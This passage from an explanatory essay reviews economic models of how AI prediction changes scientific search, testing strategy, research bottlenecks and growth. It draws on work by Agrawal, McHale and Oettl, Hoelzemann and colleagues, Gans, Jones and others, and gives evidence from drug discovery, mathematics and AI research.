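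Agrawal and colleagues outline two ways to include this kind of exploration. In the simpler way, the innovator first runs tests on a neighboring problem to improve the predictive model, then searches as before. These early tests might target candidates with the most uncertain predictions, or parts of the design space with little data. They add a fixed cost to the project.

In the other, the innovator explores and searches at the same time. Economists often study this trade-off with a "multi-armed bandit", named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying others to learn about them. The standard version doesn't fit here because the candidates are related and the search ends with the first success. Agrawal and colleagues use "contextual" bandits, in which the gambler can use each machine's features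 to predict its payout. Each order of testing produces its own hazard function, and the innovator chooses the order with the highest expected profit. An informative candidate may rank above one that is more likely to succeed, because testing it improves the predictions for later candidates.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl don't solve this extended model, and they expect researchers to need rules of thumb in practice. They do conclude from it that public subsidies for exploration could help, because much of the benefit of exploration is data that other innovators can use, which leaves companies with too little reason to explore. Data about failures is especially hard to get, because scientists seldom publish it.

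### Whether data and AI narrow the search

Publishing more data can also reduce exploration. The "streetlight effect" is named after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect can arise even when everyone is rational and the data is accurate.

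In their model, researchers choose among projects in two rounds, and everyone sees the results of the first round before the second. Suppose there are five projects and at least five researchers. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. With no data at the start, the researchers try all five projects in the first round. They have a 67% chance of finding a project worth 10, and each earns about 11 on average over both rounds. If they know from the start that one project is worth 5, choosing it in both rounds earns 10 for certain, while a researcher who explores alone earns only 9 on average. Everyone therefore chooses the known project and nobody finds a better one, because each researcher ignores the value of their own exploration to the others.

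Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this prediction in an online experiment. Revealing a medium-value project made groups 56% less likely to find the best outcome and reduced their earnings by 5%, while revealing a high-value project improved results. They then studied research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If researchers had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if the early results had all been poor. Diseases with promising early results could differ in other ways, so Hoelzemann and colleagues confirmed the result with a second analysis, which used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and that this affects what researchers discover first.

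The study concerns data, not AI. A predictive model that rates every candidate might help researchers search the whole range of possibilities, but one trained on past research could also favor areas already explored. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite studies of drug companies in which AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty.

Agrawal and colleagues allow for competition by multiplying the chance that all the innovator's own tests have failed by the chance that all the rivals' tests have failed too. An innovator may therefore prefer a problem with fewer rivals, even if the predictions for it are worse. Hoelzemann and colleagues find that the streetlight effect is weaker where competition is stronger. But in the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, AI also helps rivals replace an innovation sooner, which reduces the reward for radical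 work.

In the prioritized search model, AI changes the order in which an innovator tests the items on a fixed list. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models how AI could change which questions scientists choose. He places questions on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. A distant question can fill a larger gap in knowledge, but it takes more effort to answer with the same chance of success. The people who use the results can use AI to fill in answers between known points. If scientists know the effects of a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

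The effect on novelty depends on how wide a gap the AI can fill. Scientists ignore an AI that can fill only small gaps. With a moderately capable AI, they choose less distant questions than before so that the AI can fill the whole gap. With a more capable AI, they can choose more distant questions and the AI can still fill the gaps, so novelty increases. Gans regards even the lower novelty under moderately capable AI as efficient, because decision-makers can make full use of each discovery. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a related model by Gans in which AI assists the research itself. Modest AI again leads to more incremental work, while sufficiently powerful AI leads to more exploration.

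## Testing, bottlenecks and the pace of research

The baseline model includes the cost of each test but no cost of waiting for the result. This assumption fits drug trials poorly, since they can last for years. An innovator who ran ten trials one after another might wait decades for a success. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare sequential testing, the one-at-a-time search described so far, with parallel testing, in which the innovator chooses a batch of candidates at the start and tests them all at once.

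### Sequential and parallel testing

Parallel testing is faster, but the innovator pays for the whole batch even if the top candidate works. Another candidate helps only if all those ranked above it fail, so it belongs in the batch only if

S(z − 1) × q_z ≥ c

In the main example, which has ten candidates and a test cost of c = 0.05, the fourth candidate without AI has a success probability of q = 0.07, and there is a 75% chance that the first three all fail. Adding the fourth to the batch therefore raises the expected value by 0.053, slightly more than the cost of the test. The fifth would add only 0.042, so the best batch has four candidates, although a sequential search could run to six tests. With AI, the limit is three tests for both batch and sequential search.

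To put a price on waiting, Agrawal and colleagues discount future money. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. All the results of a batch arrive after the length of one test, while the third result of a sequential search arrives after three. Their formulas give these profits for the example:

| Time per test | Sequential, without AI | Parallel, without AI | Sequential, with AI | Parallel, with AI |
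|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.133 | 0.099 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| 1 year | 0.106 | 0.089 | 0.255 | 0.237 |
| 5 years | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.148 | 0.156 |

Sequential testing is the more profitable method when each test takes less than about 2.7 years without AI, or about 3.2 years with it. AI raises the limit here because the first test accounts for 68% of the expected profit, compared with 38% without AI, and its result arrives equally soon under both methods. Not every improvement in prediction raises the limit. With the modestly better ranking from the earlier example, it stays at about 2.7 years. Patience has a larger effect than AI, since a discount factor of 0.95 raises the limits to 5.6 years without AI and 6.5 with it.

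Agrawal and colleagues compare only testing in sequence and testing all at once, but a mixture can beat both. Suppose each test takes three years. With AI, testing the three candidates in sequence earns 0.193 and testing them all at once earns 0.192. Testing the top two together, and the third only if both fail, earns 0.202. In this example, the two-round plan is the best choice for any test time between about 1.4 and 28 years.

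### Slow and parallel, or fast and sequential

The innovator can also pay for faster tests, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that each further cut in test time costs more than the last. Faster tests are worth more in a sequential search, because each test delays all the later ones. When tests are already almost instant, a small cut in test time is worth more to a sequential searcher than to a parallel one, by a factor of nearly three without AI and about one and a half with it. Fast tests and sequential search therefore each make the other more worthwhile. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that research will tend to be either slow and parallel or fast and sequential. Better predictions may move it from the slow, parallel regime to the fast, sequential one.

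Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also suggest that research could get stuck in the slow regime when the fast one would be better for society, and that governments might have to intervene. They cite the precedent of electrification, which raised productivity substantially only after manufacturers had reorganized their factories around it. But in their equations the innovator works out the best version of each regime, including the cost of faster tests, and picks the more profitable one, so the innovator cannot get stuck. The case for intervention therefore has to rest on things the equations leave out, such as the difficulty of coordinating many changes at once and the benefits of a discovery to other people.

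The self-driving laboratory is the extreme case of the fast regime. An AI picks a candidate, a robot tests it, and the AI uses the result to pick the next, so every test also improves the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues consider materials science a promising field for this approach, since new materials typically take 10 to 20 years to reach the market. In April 2023 the Canadian government gave one of its largest ever research grants to a project to build such laboratories.

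Researchers need tests that are both quick and informative. In their 2026 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues describe how scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that screens metal-organic frameworks for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the selected frameworks would bind the gas well enough, and one of the scientists replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. Drug research has a different problem, because a robot may be able to make and screen a molecule overnight but cannot shorten the time a chronic disease takes to respond.

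### Whether better predictions make testing more valuable

Agrawal and colleagues argue that prediction and testing capacity are complements, meaning that improving either one raises the return on improving the other. They suggest that progress in each could therefore lead to further progress in the other. They don't check whether the two are complements in their own profit formulas, which give the claim mixed support.

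Within a single search, AI reduces the gain from cheaper tests but raises the gain from faster ones. When the cost per test, c, falls slightly, profit rises by the fall multiplied by D, the expected number of tests. AI cuts D from 4.83 to 2.39 in the main example, so lowering c from 0.05 to 0.04 is worth 0.048 without AI but only 0.024 with it. Starting from instant tests, AI raises the value of a small change in test time by about 40%, because delay postpones a larger profit.

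The answer changes if AI makes new searches worth starting. When a test costs c = 0.12, nobody would begin the search without AI, because even the best candidate has only a 10% chance of success. With AI, the top two candidates are worth testing, and the search earns 0.15. A slight reduction in the cost of testing is therefore valuable only with AI.

The flywheel argument works best for a laboratory with a long queue of similar problems and capacity for only a limited number of tests. Such a laboratory should test only the top candidate for each problem, which yields 0.05 per test without AI and 0.20 with it, so capacity for one more test is worth four times as much with AI. The length of the queue in practice has to be measured, because the model covers only a single search.

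### Four stages of research

In the 2026 chapter, the search for designs is one part of a longer process. A team must find a question, an idea for answering it and a design that puts the idea into practice, and then test the design.

| Stage | Measure of productivity | Example from drug discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Question | α, the chance that the team finds a question in a given period | Which protein is malfunctioning? |
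| Idea | βA, the chance of finding a usable idea, which grows with the stock of ideas A | What kind of molecule might correct it? |
| Design | γ, the chance that a tested design works | Which molecule exactly? |
| Testing | δ, the number of tests one scientist can run in a period | Does it bind to the protein? |

Multiplying the four gives the number of successful designs per scientist, and dividing by A gives research productivity:

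ω = α × β × γ × δ

Agrawal and colleagues assume that each team has enough scientists to run all the tests it expects to need. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of finding a question and then a 20% chance of finding an idea, so it averages 0.1 successful designs per period. If γ is 0.05, each success takes 20 tests on average. At one test per scientist, the team needs 20 people, and output is 0.005 per scientist. If AI raises γ to 0.5, the team needs only two people and output per scientist rises tenfold, to 0.05, but the team makes no more discoveries. Total output rises only if the other 18 scientists can find questions and ideas of their own.

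Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, infers from the product that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole pipeline. A very low δ does make ω very low, but it doesn't limit the proportional gain from improving another stage. A tenfold rise in γ gives a tenfold rise in ω, however slow testing is. Oettl also argues that AI has transformed drug design and so moved the bottleneck to clinical trials, which take ten years or more, but a pure product cannot represent such a shift.

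When testing takes up most of a project's time, speeding up design shortens the project only slightly. If a project needs one year of design and nine of testing, making design ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 9.1. Even instant design would save only one year, while doubling the speed of testing would save four and a half.

### Weak links and estimates of growth

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which machines perform. A parameter θ determines how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. When θ is 0, the tasks combine as in a product, and unlimited improvement in some of them brings unlimited progress. When θ is −1, they combine like the years in the drug project. Jones treats −1 as typical of scientific fields, based on his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. This evidence is indirect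 because the study measured how differences between people affect a team's output, and machines may combine differently.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labor. With θ at −1, progress per dollar would increase only 2.25-fold if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already perform. Removing those tasks as a constraint gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the freed third of the budget on the remaining tasks gives another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still need microscopes or particle accelerators, the increase is only 1.44-fold.

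Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people now do. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of those tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast. If they did 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. So Jones expects far more acceleration in mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is cognitive, than in drug development.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy, including research, and call the slow tasks "weak links". In the preliminary version of March 2026, AI that continues the historical pattern of automation raises US growth from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060. An important input to these simulations is shaky. To measure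 past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is lower still. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.55% and GDP by no more than 0.90% in total over ten years. But as Agrawal and colleagues point out, he leaves out changes to the process of science because he considers large ones unlikely within the decade. His estimate measures the gain from using AI in ordinary production, so it isn't evidence that research won't speed up. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues would call a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

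### Evidence from laboratories

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, seemed for a time to be the best evidence of acceleration. He reported that scientists at a large company who received an AI tool for designing materials discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the research. The study would have been close to a direct test of the Hassabis hypothesis, that access to predictive models increases discovery, but it can no longer be used as evidence.

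Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. This supports their view that prediction makes testing more valuable. It fits less well with their four-stage equation, where a better design model lets a team shrink. The two may be compatible if AlphaFold made more projects worth starting, as AI does in the example with c = 0.12. Hiring is an input to research, so the finding doesn't show that the laboratories discovered more.

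Counts of papers can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Agrawal and colleagues report a study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers, in which scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, on a somewhat narrower range of topics. The difference in output may arise because productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI. In another study they cite, by Kusumegi and colleagues, adopting language models is associated with a 36% to 60% rise in output, depending on the preprint repository. Some of that rise may come from faster writing. The extra papers also need reviewers, so peer review could become another bottleneck.

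AI-discovered drugs have so far passed phase II trials at about the usual rate, and for one of them, testing has taken much longer than design. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which it nominated in early 2021. Xu and colleagues published the results of a phase IIa trial with 71 patients in 2025, after more than four years of testing. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 with a placebo. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small.

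### Fields where checking is cheap

Mathematics has no such delay when a computer can check the proof. Lean, a language for writing proofs, comes with a program that checks every step. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Agrawal and colleagues cite, used Lean in 2024 to solve competition-level problems.

Agrawal and colleagues expect a human to remain the "primary architect" of a proof, supplying the intuition that guides the search. They also think mathematicians must verify that a strategy an AI proposes is sound. Automatic checking makes this verification less important, because the AI can try a doubtful strategy and have the resulting proof checked. Their argument for human involvement is stronger at the question stage, where somebody has to decide which conjectures are worth proving.

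Easy checking also makes it less useful for AI to rank a short list, because the innovator can test every candidate. If tests in the main example were free, the innovator would try all ten candidates, and AI would raise the chance of discovery only from 43.5% to 45.4%. In mathematics the possible proofs are endless, so the gain has to come from generating arguments worth checking.

AI research should be another fast field, because its experiments run on computers. Oettl notes that in software, AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without acting in the physical world. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI researchers to run thousands of experiments a day, though a scientist still has to check whether a better score reflects a real advance or overfitting, where the model has learned quirks of its training data. Leading AI models also take ever-larger budgets to train, so ideas that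 have to be tried at full scale are expensive to test, and researchers benefit from choosing carefully among them.

Choosing which ideas to test is a prediction problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues gave a system built on GPT-4.1 pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better in experiments. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. On questions about language processing it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, no better than chance. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most in such cases, where there are many past results to learn from and human predictions are poor. The system was also right 64% of the time on unpublished ideas. If exactly one of two ideas works, testing the system's choice first at that accuracy reduces the expected number of experiments needed to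 find it from 1.50 to 1.36.
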